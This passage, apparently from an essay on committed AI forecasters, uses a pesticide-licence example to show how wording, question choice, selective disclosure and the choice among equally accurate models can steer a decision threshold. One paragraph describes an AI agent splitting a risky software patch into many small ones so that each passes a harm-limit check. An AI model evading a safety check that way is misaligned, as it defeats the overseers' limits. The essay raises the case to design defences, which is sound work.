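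Irrelevant remarks can matter as well. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had fifteen models forecast stock returns. Each model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave the probability that the next one would fall in a certain range, with each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated how far the answers were from any coherent set of probabilities. For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the average distance was 0.002, so moving each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points would typically make them coherent. This was the best result of the fifteen, and the worst was Mistral Small 3.2's, at about 20 points.

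They next tested only GPT-OSS-120B, adding short notes from the person asking. Two notes had the largest effects. One expressed optimism about the stock, and the other gave a gut feeling of "around 70%" from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Such notes could make the answers about ten times as incoherent, raising the distance to roughly two points. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made a statistically significant difference. 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, so chance is not the main explanation.

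The pesticide answers of 1.5% and 3.5% also differ by two percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. This test would not detect a note that moved the whole forecast to a different but coherent set of probabilities, which is the kind of note that would be most useful to a manufacturer.

Results from other tasks suggest that some wording changes matter much more than others. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), where language models label data for business research, rearranging the clauses of the instructions shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. If forecasters behave similarly, the manufacturer would steer the forecast more by restructuring the sentence than by swapping "contaminate" for "pollute".

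Translating a question is another way to reword it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models political questionnaires in several languages and found that their apparent politics depended on the language. Several of these differences persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, but others disappeared, including a 2.1-point difference on the economic scale between GPT-3.5's Spanish and English answers. A regulator that accepts applications in two official languages may therefore get different answers from a model depending on which language the applicant uses.

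There is also some evidence that forecasts can withstand rewording. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a system that forecasts time series partly from written descriptions of their shape. When another model paraphrased the descriptions, the forecaster's mean squared error changed by at most 0.002. This is encouraging, but the system's own developers ran the test. An average error can also stay the same while individual forecasts move up and down, and the manufacturer needs only one forecast to move down.

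*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of models' preferences, found that rewording had a statistically significant effect in 10% of comparisons, while changing the deployment context had a significant effect in 37%. This suggests that an uncommitted system prompt may give more room for steering than the wording of the question.

### When the wording carries information

A defender of these systems could reply that a sensible predictor should respond to wording, because it can reveal something about the person asking. A hydrologist who asks about a specific breakdown product may know it is a problem. Andrews and Sarkar concede that optimism about a stock might have some basis, but add that most of their notes should still lead to coherent probabilities, even if a note justifies a different forecast.

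Under the definition of Scientist AI's output, the choice of wording does not count as evidence, because the fact that somebody phrased the question in a certain way is not part of the context x. If that fact is relevant, the operator can add it to x as a record of who asked what and when.

Wording also stops being informative once people choose it for its effect. If an optimistic tone lowered the predicted risk, every manufacturer would adopt one, and the tone would no longer distinguish safe pesticides from dangerous ones. If the predictor had a record of all 200 wordings the manufacturer tried, the tone of the submitted one should not affect its prediction.

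Some small changes of wording do justify a different answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared two ways of giving a language model new information, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". It used 240 everyday situations, each with one fact that made a conclusion more likely and one that made it less likely. Across 15 model set-ups, the new fact moved the model's probability in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, presenting the fact as hearsay reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

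A careful person would discount hearsay too, and nobody knows the right discount for these examples. But in several of the set-ups, hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which discounting alone cannot explain. Jhang's study is a single-author preprint about everyday inference, so it can only suggest how a forecaster would behave.

The same distinction matters in a licence application. The predictor will usually give a lower probability of contamination if x contains "the field trial found clean wells" than if it contains "the manufacturer reports that the field trial found clean wells". If the manufacturer writes its own claim into x as an established fact, even an honest answer will be too low, because it rests on a condition that nobody has verified. The regulator therefore has to check the conditions in x as carefully as the question itself.

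### Near-paraphrases

Two questions can look like paraphrases but be about different events. Forecasting platforms try to prevent this by giving each question resolution criteria, the rules for deciding afterwards whether the event happened. Every question in Paleka and colleagues' datasets has a title, detailed criteria and a resolution date. When the researchers generate related questions, they use a language model to check the criteria and reject any set of questions without the intended logical relationship.

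In the pesticide question, "exceed the legal limit" could mean that any single sample is over the limit, or that a well's yearly average is. The first event is more likely, because a well can have one bad reading in an otherwise clean year. "The compound will exceed the limit" also differs from "inspectors will record the compound above the limit", since inspectors record nothing in wells they never test.

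Suppose the correct answers are 3% for any single sample and 1.5% for the annual average. A manufacturer that asks about the annual average gets 1.5%, which is the right answer to that question. A test of paraphrase invariance would not detect the substitution, because the two questions are not paraphrases. Better training would not help either, since the exact posterior gives the same two numbers. The regulator can only catch the substitution by reading the question's criteria and comparing them with what the law requires.

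## Choosing which questions are asked

Premise 3 is that the decision at hand settles which queries people ask. To separate this from errors of wording, suppose the regulator has a perfect predictor, which always returns the exact posterior. The manufacturer can no longer gain by rewording its question, but it can still ask about only part of the event, add a condition, or show the regulator only some of the answers. A pesticide with a 3% risk can then still get its licence under the 2% rule, even if every number the regulator sees is correct and comes with a valid proof.

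### Dividing the event

Suppose farmers would use the pesticide near twelve sites with monitored wells. For each site, the manufacturer asks whether the first well to exceed the legal limit in the next ten years will be there. The predictor returns 0.25% for each site, which is below the 2% limit. Only one site can be first, so the probabilities can be added, and the probability that a well at one of the twelve sites exceeds the legal limit is 12 × 0.25% = 3%.

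This works for a risk of any size. The pesticide needs only two parts of 1.5%, while a compound with a 60% risk would need 31 equal parts. The manufacturer could also divide the event by time and ask, for each of the next ten years, whether the first breach will happen in that year. The answers would average 0.3%.

Without the word "first", the events could overlap, because a compound that persists in one soil may well persist in others. If contamination at one site nearly always meant contamination at all twelve, the answer for each site would be close to 3% and the manufacturer would gain almost nothing by dividing the question. When events overlap, the overall risk lies between the largest single answer and the sum of the answers.

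The regulator can prevent this by applying its limit to the whole event. Bengio and colleagues let users of Scientist AI combine statements with "and" and "not", which together can express "or", so one query can cover all twelve sites. Deciding what counts as the whole event is harder. If the manufacturer sells the compound under three brand names, each with a 1% risk, the regulator has to know whether its limit applies to each brand or to the compound. Opponents of the pesticide can also combine events, adding fish deaths and residues on fruit to groundwater contamination until the total risk exceeds 2%.

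An AI agent could exploit a safety threshold in the same way. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch, which the deployment software permits only if the predicted harms stay within predefined limits. An agent that split a risky patch into a dozen small ones might get each of them approved. Because the predictor is stateless, the deployment software would have to keep a running total of the predicted harms or list the earlier patches in the context of each new query.

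### Adding a condition

Suppose that farmers follow the label, which limits how much they spray and how near to wells, with probability 0.8. The risk of contamination is 1% if they follow it and 11% if they don't. The overall risk is the weighted average:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

If the manufacturer puts "farmers follow the label" into the context x, the predictor returns 1%. A regulator could easily overlook this condition, because a licence normally covers a pesticide only when farmers use it as directed. The manufacturer has not claimed that farmers will comply, and 1% is the correct answer to its question. The regulator makes a mistake only if it compares 1% with a limit meant for the actual risk. An environmental group could ask what happens if farmers ignore the label and report 11%, which would be just as correct.

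Adding almost any condition relevant to contamination can lower the predicted probability of contamination. The overall probability is an average of the probability if the condition holds and the probability if it doesn't, so unless the two are equal, one is below the average. The manufacturer can try conditions on soil type, rainfall and spraying season, and each time keep whichever case gives the lower probability.

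The regulator can check such a condition by asking how likely it is. If x has probability c, then

P(y | x) ≥ (P(y) − (1 − c)) / c

because contamination in the cases that x leaves out cannot be more likely than those cases themselves. With an overall risk of 3%, a condition that is 99% likely cannot bring the answer below about 2.02%. One that is 80% likely could bring it to zero. A condition therefore needs a chance of at least about 1% of failing before it can get this pesticide its licence.

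Some conditions belong in the query, such as the licence itself. The regulator should assume only as much compliance as it can enforce. With these figures, the overall risk falls below 2% once compliance exceeds 90%, and the manufacturer could earn its licence honestly by paying for training that raises compliance above that level.

Even so, the 1% may be too low for farmers who comply only because they have to. Those who follow the label by choice may have better equipment or deeper water tables, which would account for part of the difference between 1% and 11%. A regulator that plans to enforce the label needs to know the risk when it makes farmers comply, which causal models distinguish from the risk observed among farmers who already do.

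If the regulator accepted any of these questions, even a predictor that makes no mistakes could give answers from 0.25% for a single site to 11% for farmers who ignore the label, depending on which question was asked.

### Showing only some of the answers

Suppose the regulator now adds up the risks from all the sites, but lets the manufacturer run the queries. Ten sites have a risk of 0.05% each and two have 1.25% each, which again adds up to 3%. The manufacturer submits only the ten low answers, which add up to 0.5%.

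The manufacturer chose which sites to leave out, and it would have had no reason to hide two more low answers, so the regulator should suspect that the missing answers are high. Economists call the full version of this reasoning the unravelling argument. If the regulator instead assumed that the missing sites were like the rest, it would estimate the total at 0.6% and grant the licence.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number inside. The seller may say nothing or state a minimum, but may not lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. For the same reason, they should expect a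 box without a label to be empty.

Suppose, for example, that the answer about the pesticide is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%, and that the manufacturer pays a levy that rises with the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator took silence to mean the average, 3%, manufacturers with 1% or 2% would pay less by showing their answers. Those with 3%, 4% or 5% would gain nothing by doing so, and their average is 4%. Once the regulator takes silence to mean 4%, manufacturers with 3% show their answers too, which raises the average of the rest to 4.5%. Those with 4% then show theirs, and the regulator takes silence to mean 5%.

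Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that can withhold facts but not misreport them. In the levy example, the manufacturer can always reveal everything, so it will never choose a report that makes the regulator overestimate the risk. A rational regulator's estimates are also correct on average, so if they are never too high, they can't be too low either. The manufacturer's report must therefore reveal everything that matters to the regulator's estimate.

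With a licence, unlike a levy, the regulator can only say yes or no. A manufacturer with a 3% answer has no reason to distinguish itself from one with 5%, since the regulator would refuse both. This does no harm as long as the regulator also refuses manufacturers that stay silent. Vague reports are more of a problem, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that yes-or-no choices can leave room for them. Suppose half the manufacturers have a 1% answer and half have 2.8%, and all of them truthfully report "below 3%". Their average is 1.9%, so a regulator that relies on its best estimate would license them all. Those with 1% would get a licence either way, so they have no reason to be more precise. The regulator can avoid this by requiring the exact number.

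Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only k of the seller's N facts. In one equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, a regulator with time to read only ten of 200 answers should assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst of the ten. This is a rule of thumb, because Milgrom's proof assumes that the facts are independent given the product's quality, and answers from a single predictor are not independent in this way.

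### When a missing answer proves little

The unravelling argument requires that the manufacturer cannot misreport an answer, which a committed predictor and a valid proof ensure. It also requires the regulator to know which queries were possible and to know that the manufacturer could have asked them. Steering becomes possible again if either of these assumptions fails.

Grossman's buyers know how many apples a box can hold, but nobody can list every question about a pesticide. Suppose the compound turns into a second chemical that moves more easily through soil, and only the manufacturer knows this. The regulator has no reason to expect an answer about the second chemical, so it won't notice or be suspicious when the application doesn't include one.

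The regulator may also know of a question but not whether the manufacturer asked it. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails when the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common theme of later work.

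Suppose the 2% limit also applies to a protected spring. The predictor's answer for the spring is either 1% or 6%, and the regulator considers 1% nine times as likely, so its own estimate is 1.5%. If it knows that the manufacturer asked, silence means 6% and it refuses. But suppose that half of all manufacturers never ask. Out of 100, 50 have no answer, 45 have 1% and show it, and 5 have 6% and hide it. The average risk among the 55 silent manufacturers is

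(50 × 1.5% + 5 × 6%) / 55 ≈ 1.9%

A regulator that uses its best estimate whenever an answer is missing would license all 55, including the five with a 6% risk.

A manufacturer that could have asked a question but chose not to has a weaker excuse for not knowing the answer. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who secretly decides what to find out. If the sender can prove news that is better than what the receiver already believes, then in equilibrium the receiver interprets every report in the least favourable way consistent with it.

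With a public predictor, the regulator can ask the missing question itself for a few cents. This is a big advantage over the buyers in Grossman's example, who can't look inside the box. Asking the question doesn't help if the query needs the manufacturer's unpublished trial data as context, and the manufacturer may argue that disclosing the data would expose trade secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs rule out full disclosure only if they outweigh its benefits. The price of a query is far too small to do that, but the loss of a valuable formula might be large enough.

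Because the deployment software can withhold risky predictions, a manufacturer could also hide an answer and blame the software. The software could prevent this by signing a record each time it withholds an answer. The manufacturer could then prove that the software had withheld an answer, and the regulator could treat any missing answer without a record as suspicious.

### Choosing questions before the answers are known

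Even a manufacturer that must reveal every answer can gain by choosing its questions well. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies a sender who designs an investigation without knowing how it will turn out and must then report the full result. Its main example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's choices include "what questions to ask an expert witness".

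30% of defendants are guilty, so without an investigation the judge acquits them all. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict exactly that 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three out of seven of the innocent. It incriminates 30% + 70% × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of these are guilty, which makes convicting as good a choice for the judge as acquitting, and she convicts them all even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

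Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's probabilities after the investigation average out to the 30% she started with. In this case she assigns a 0% probability of guilt to 40% of defendants and a 50% probability to the other 60%, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor can aim for any set of probabilities that meets this requirement.

A pesticide manufacturer could do the same with a laboratory test, if it chooses the test and the regulator adds the result to the query's context. As before, the breakdown theory has a probability of 90% and implies a risk of 1%, and the persistence theory has a probability of 10% and implies a risk of 21%. Suppose the test never raises a false alarm but misses 45% of persistent compounds. Out of 1,000 compounds like this one, 900 break down and pass, and 45 of the 100 persistent ones also pass. Persistent compounds are about 4.8% of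 those that pass, so the predictor's answer after a pass is a risk of about 1.95%.

| Test | Chance of a licence | Answer after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | (3% without a test) |
| Perfect | 90% | 1% |
| Misses 45% of persistent compounds | 94.5% | 1.95% |

The manufacturer prefers the worse test, but the rule about averages limits the chance that a compound passes. That chance is highest when a passing compound gets an answer just under 2% and a failing one gets the maximum, 21%. If p is the chance of passing, p × 2% + (1 − p) × 21% = 3%, so p is at most 18/19, or about 94.7%.

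By its own standard, the regulator is no worse off than it would be with no test, since every compound it licenses has an estimated risk below 2%. But it licenses 45 more persistent compounds out of 1,000 than it would with a perfect test. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the receiver knows how the investigation works. A regulator that believed the test caught every persistent compound would wrongly put the risk after a pass at 1%.

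Thresholds make this possible. A sender gains when the receiver would otherwise make a decision the sender doesn't want, and when small changes in the receiver's beliefs would not change that decision. Both conditions hold for a pesticide with a predicted risk of 3%. Bad news does not hurt the manufacturer, because the regulator was going to refuse anyway, while good news can win the licence. If the manufacturer instead paid a levy proportional to the predicted risk, no test would change its expected levy, because the answers must average 3%.

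The manufacturer may not have to commit to a test in advance. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in a broad class of games, a sender who already knows the facts and may withhold some of them can do about as well as one who committed to a test beforehand. This depends on which equilibrium the two sides reach, and it is harder to achieve when the regulator insists on exact answers.

### When a choice of question is innocent

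A manufacturer accused of steering could object that somebody has to choose the questions. A predictor can answer endless questions about one pesticide, and no neutral list of them exists. Choosing to ask about ten years rather than five or twenty affects the answer. The regulator has to make such choices too, so the manufacturer could argue that choosing is not in itself a fault.

This is right but incomplete, because the earlier criterion still applies: a choice is steering if the person would have chosen differently had the answers been different. If the regulator asks about ten years because the statute requires it, it would have asked the same question whatever the answer. But if the manufacturer asks about the whole event, gets 3%, and then submits the twelve sites separately, it is steering, because it would have submitted the first answer if that had been 1.5%.

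Taken literally, the criterion misses a manufacturer that divides every event into twelve parts as a matter of policy, without looking at any answers. The manufacturer would make the same choice whatever the answers were, but only because it knows that a part can never be more likely than the whole. The criterion also misses a manufacturer that picks an insensitive test before seeing the result. It therefore has to cover effects that the person making the choice expected. Under this broader criterion, the first manufacturer is steering if it would have no reason to divide the event when the regulator adds up the parts.

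The criterion can also be too strict. After getting 3%, a careful regulator might ask what causes most of the risk and learn that it falls to 1% when farmers follow the label. It would not have asked this if the first answer had been 0.3%, but there is nothing wrong with investigating a bad result. The criterion should therefore apply only to the question that settles the decision. The regulator can ask any number of follow-up questions if it still compares the 3% with its limit. If it decides to make training compulsory, it has changed the terms of the licence and should ask for the overall risk under the new terms, including the risk from farmers who still ignore the label.

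## Why equally credible models give different answers

Premise 4 is that there is only one committed model. It could easily be false, since several companies may commit predictors and one company may commit several versions. Having several models to choose from could help the manufacturer, because good predictors often give different answers. When equally accurate models disagree on individual cases, this is called predictive multiplicity.

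In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) describes an experiment in which Breiman trained a neural network 100 times on the same data, starting from different random numbers each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on the test data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that, because of this effect, data alone may not reveal which model generated them.

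Researchers now call the collection of good models the Rashomon set. If H is the class of models under consideration, L(h) is the average loss of model h on some dataset, and h* is the model with the lowest loss, the set is

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

The loss could be the share of cases a model gets wrong, or the Brier score. The tolerance ε is how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as equally good. Models in the set can still be inaccurate, because if h* predicts badly, so does every other model in H.

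Researchers have to choose the tolerance, and many use a round number such as 1%. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, use a statistical test instead. They treat two models as equally good if the difference in their test results could be due to chance, so the tolerance shrinks as the test set grows.

### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a regulator tests three committed predictors on five older pesticides, none of which went on to contaminate groundwater. The predictors gave these probabilities of contamination:

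| Pesticide | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.00003 |
| B | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.00003 |
| C | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.003 |
| D | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.003 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

The three models gave the same five numbers in different orders, so they have the same Brier score, about 0.0004. They are equally accurate by that measure, but under the 2% rule they agree only on pesticide E.

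Two common measures, ambiguity and discrepancy, compare a baseline model with the other models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases in which at least one other model would reverse the baseline's decision. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single other model would reverse. If model 1 is the baseline, model 2 reverses the decisions on A and B, and model 3 reverses those on C and D, so ambiguity is 4/5 (80%) and discrepancy is 2/5 (40%). Discrepancy is the relevant figure if the regulator switches to a single other model for all pesticides, while ambiguity is relevant if each applicant can choose its own model.

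The models differ by only 0.2 percentage points on A and B, so counting reversed decisions may exaggerate the disagreement. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) instead counts cases whose estimated risk could change by at least a set amount, δ. If δ is one percentage point, only C and D count, and both ambiguity and discrepancy are 40%.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon propose a measure for single cases, the Rashomon capacity. It uses a standard measure of how far a probability p is from another probability q, in bits:

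D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The calculation gives each model a weight w and looks for the compromise probability q with the smallest weighted average divergence from the models' answers. It then takes the weights that make this smallest average as large as possible:

C = max over w of (min over q of Σ wᵢ D(pᵢ‖q)), and the Rashomon capacity is 2^C

For a yes-or-no question, the capacity is 1 if all the models give the same answer, and 2 if one is certain of yes and another is certain of no. For pesticide C, the best compromise is about 1.9%, which is roughly 0.004 bits from both 1% and 3%, so the capacity is 2^0.004, or about 1.003.

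That is almost the minimum, even though two of the models would lead the regulator to refuse pesticide C and the third would lead it to license the pesticide. Answers of 10% and 90% would give a capacity of about 1.4. The measure suits questions where models' answers can span the whole scale, but a regulator with a 2% limit would learn more from counting changes of at least δ, or from the range of reachable answers.

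### How models with equal scores come to disagree

An accuracy score is an average over many cases, so two models can score the same while getting different cases wrong. Two models that each misclassify 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of them, which happens when they never misclassify the same case. Lockfisch and colleagues describe error as the "space" for disagreement. They cite a result that two independently trained copies of a network disagree about as often as each is wrong, for networks whose averaged predictions are well calibrated. Predictions are well calibrated when events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

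Small differences in probability are also hard to detect from outcomes. Suppose the true risk for a group of similar pesticides is 3%, and one model estimates 3% while another estimates 1%. It would take outcomes from about 230 of these pesticides, on average, to favour the better model by twenty to one. A regulator that had to follow each pesticide for ten years would probably never have that many.

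When the data support several models equally well, the builder's choices and chance determine which one the builder gets. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) list these choices, such as how to formulate the problem, which features and training data to use, and what type of model to train. Even builders who make the same choices can get different models, because training a neural network starts from random numbers. Lockfisch and colleagues note that the number of solutions training can converge to grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

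Companies have the same problem when they retrain a model already in use. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that they call it churn and try to reduce it because predictions that change without becoming more accurate can disrupt systems that rely on them.

### Where the data are silent

An exact Bayesian predictor averages over all its theories, so it would have no random starting point and would not pick one model from the Rashomon set. Two such predictors can still disagree if their builders chose different priors. In Scientist AI, this could happen if the builders wrote the theories in different languages.

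Suppose all the field trials of the pesticide took place in warm soil, but the licence is for a cold region. According to one theory, bacteria destroy the compound at any temperature, and the risk of contamination in the cold region is 1%. According to the other, bacteria destroy it only in warm soil, and the risk is 21%. Both theories assign the same probability to every warm-soil result, so the trials cannot change the odds between them.

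The first builder gives the warm-only theory a prior of 10%, and its predictor returns 3%, as in the original example. The second gives it 2.5%, and its predictor returns 0.975 × 1% + 0.025 × 21% = 1.5%. Both predictors fit all the data equally well, and both answers are honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

A trial in cold soil would help. As in the earlier example, suppose a clean result is 90% likely if bacteria destroy the compound and 30% likely if they don't, and that repeated trials are independent given the theory. The predictors would then answer as follows:

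| Results in cold soil | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 3.00% | 1.50% |
| One clean | 1.71% | 1.17% |
| Three clean | 1.08% | 1.02% |
| One contaminated | 9.75% | 4.04% |
| Four contaminated | 20.93% | 20.68% |

After one clean trial, both answers are below 2%, and after three they are nearly equal. But if the first trial finds contamination, the gap grows from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, because the first predictor now gives the warm-only theory a substantial probability while the second still gives it a low one. After enough contaminated trials, both give it a high probability.

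More data therefore removes a disagreement between priors if the theories make different predictions about that data and every predictor gives the correct theory some probability. A thousand further trials in warm soil would leave the answers at 3% and 1.5%. Even data that would settle the disagreement may come too late, since nobody can observe ten years of use before deciding whether to allow that use.

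More data can reduce disagreement that comes from randomness in training, but two networks may still approximate the same posterior differently. To reduce the remaining disagreement, their builders would need to train the networks more accurately or average several of them.

If enough outcomes are known, researchers can also correct the models directly. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) builds on an earlier observation that when two models differ substantially across a region of cases, at least one of them must be suboptimal there. The method finds the two models that disagree most on cases with known outcomes. It then takes the one with the worse Brier score where they disagree and moves its predictions towards the outcomes and the average of all the models. When repeated, this process often brought the disagreement close to zero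 while keeping accuracy competitive.

The method needs known outcomes for similar cases, which a regulator may not have for a new type of pesticide. It also does not correct a mistake that all the models share. If every builder overlooked the warm-only theory, their predictors would all give the same wrong answer, 1%.

### How often models disagree

Most of the recent measurements come from image classifiers and small scoring systems. They usually show how often models choose different categories, and give little information about gaps such as that between 1.5% and 3%.

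Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 networks to classify five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The copies' accuracy varied by up to 16%, but across all the main experiments, only two networks were significantly worse in the statistical test than the best of their group. A copy's performance on one set of images was also a poor guide to its performance on another, so a hospital could not identify the best copy by testing.

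An image counted as unstable if the 50 copies did not all give the same diagnosis. With one network design, 1.2% of blood cell images were unstable, and with another, 50% of breast ultrasounds were. This standard is strict, since one differing diagnosis makes an image unstable, but someone looking for a favourable diagnosis would need only one copy that gave it.

Larger networks increased the share of stable images when they were also more accurate. When the team replaced a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on both retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, and the share of stable images rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points respectively. On X-rays, neither accuracy nor overall stability changed much, but about 5% of the images switched from stable to unstable or the reverse, so the larger network changed which patients received arbitrary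 predictions.

Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement in a study of Catalan prisons, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They examined RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. They used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 to identify who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They built simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for things such as a prisoner's education or age at first offence, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

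Their search produced 78 models within 1% of the best result on the training data. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and for nearly 70% of people all 78 agreed. The models agreed this often even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts.

Equally accurate models could have disagreed far more than these did. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on how often the models in any group must agree, reached when their errors are spread as evenly as possible. For 78 models that each misclassify 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the basic scoring systems in the study, the limit is about 54%. The actual models agreed much more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that extra requirements may have contributed, such as the rules that signs of rehabilitation could never raise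 the predicted risk and that error rates had to be similar for different groups of people.

The disagreements were mostly about people whose scores were close to the dividing line between the two predictions. The pesticide's 3% risk is similarly close to the regulator's limit, so equally good predictors could disagree about whether it passes. A compound with a risk of 40% would probably be refused whichever good predictor the regulator used.

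The 91% also comes from one prison system, one simple type of model and a sample of the Rashomon set. Singh and Castillo did not test whether some other model in the set could reverse the prediction for a particular person. They note that earlier studies often found more disagreement, including on data from COMPAS, a similar tool used in American courts.

Evidence about language models is more limited. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) studied groups of equally accurate models made by fine-tuning two older language models, BERT and T0, for tasks such as recognising paraphrases and classifying bank customers. They wanted to decide which predictions a human expert should review. Checking several models instead of one left far fewer mistakes unreviewed and moderately increased the number of cases sent to the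 expert. This suggests that the models' disagreements are informative, but fine-tuned classifiers are very different from a system that forecasts groundwater contamination.

AI forecasters could disagree more or less than these models do. Many learn from similar internet text, so they may share mistakes, as the Catalan models did. But forecasting questions are often about new situations, where the training data contain little relevant evidence and priors matter most.

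### Arbitrariness and freedom

On one reading, multiplicity undermines decisions based on a single model. Hsu and du Pin Calmon give the example of a lender that refuses someone a loan when an equally accurate model would have approved it. The applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used this model, and a different random seed is not a good reason. Similarly, if one predictor gives 3% for the pesticide and an equally good one gives 1.5%, the manufacturer can object to a refusal based on the first, and people who drink the groundwater can object to a licence based on the second.

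Jain and colleagues dispute the word "arbitrary". They call a model arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes. By that definition no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary, since all of them predict about equally well. They accept that relying on one model can be unfair for other reasons, for example if many institutions use it and it rejects the same people every time. Their definition is less reassuring when the parties have different purposes. The 1.5% predictor serves the manufacturer's purpose very well, but it serves the regulator's only if 1.5% is about right.

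Multiplicity can also be seen as giving builders the freedom to choose a simpler, fairer or more robust model from many that are equally accurate. In the Catalan study, the simple scoring systems did about as well as CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people who reoffended and for those who didn't, was 70.0% for the scoring systems and 70.7% for CatBoost. If a committed predictor used a simpler model, outsiders could also read the committed file and judge whether it was reasonable.

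The gains in fairness are less certain. By searching among models within 1% of the best, Singh and Castillo reduced the largest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality to about 5 percentage points on the 2019 releases, compared with 15 for RisCanvi. But their basic scoring systems, not selected for fairness, already had an average gap of about 6 points in how often they missed reoffenders, so most of the improvement over RisCanvi came from better models. Jain and colleagues add that a model chosen because it is fairer on one population may be less fair on another. They also warn that all the good models may share a bias, which choosing among them cannot remove.

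Singh and Castillo propose settling doubtful cases by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the average basic scoring system, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as high risk from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They defend the rule, which they apply to everyone, on the grounds that an overestimate harms the prisoner. For a pesticide, using the lowest estimate would give the benefit of the doubt to the manufacturer. An underestimate would harm the people who drink the water, so the same reasoning would lead the regulator to use the highest estimate.

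## Choosing a committed model after the questions are known

Suppose that, contrary to premise 4, twenty builders have committed predictors and the regulator accepts an answer from any of them. The manufacturer can put an identical query to all twenty and submit the lowest answer with a valid proof. It doesn't have to reword or divide the question, because equally good models disagree. How much it gains depends mainly on how similar the models are and how freely the regulator lets it choose.

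### Secret commitments, public lists and switching

The regulator is worst off if it doesn't know that other models exist. A builder could commit to twenty predictors, publish the hashes under different company names, wait for the manufacturer's application, and open only the commitment whose predictor gives the lowest answer. The file would match its hash, and the regulator could learn nothing about the nineteen unopened predictors from their hashes. A Merkle tree makes this easier, since a builder can put all twenty under one root and later open just one.

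The regulator therefore has to control the number of commitments as well as check the one it sees. For example, it could keep a single register, allow each builder one entry a year, and require builders to open every entry. It would also have to find out who owns each company on the register.

With a public list, the regulator at least knows the alternatives and can run them itself. European pesticide regulation is an example, although its models simulate how water carries a compound down through soil and return a concentration rather than a probability. An expert group, FOCUS (2000), defined standard groundwater scenarios and set them up in the models PEARL, PELMO and PRZM, with a fourth, MACRO, for one location. The applicant selects one appropriate model and, under FOCUS guidance, runs it on all the relevant scenarios and compares the results with a limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre. The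 country that reviews the application may run a different model, but should justify the change.

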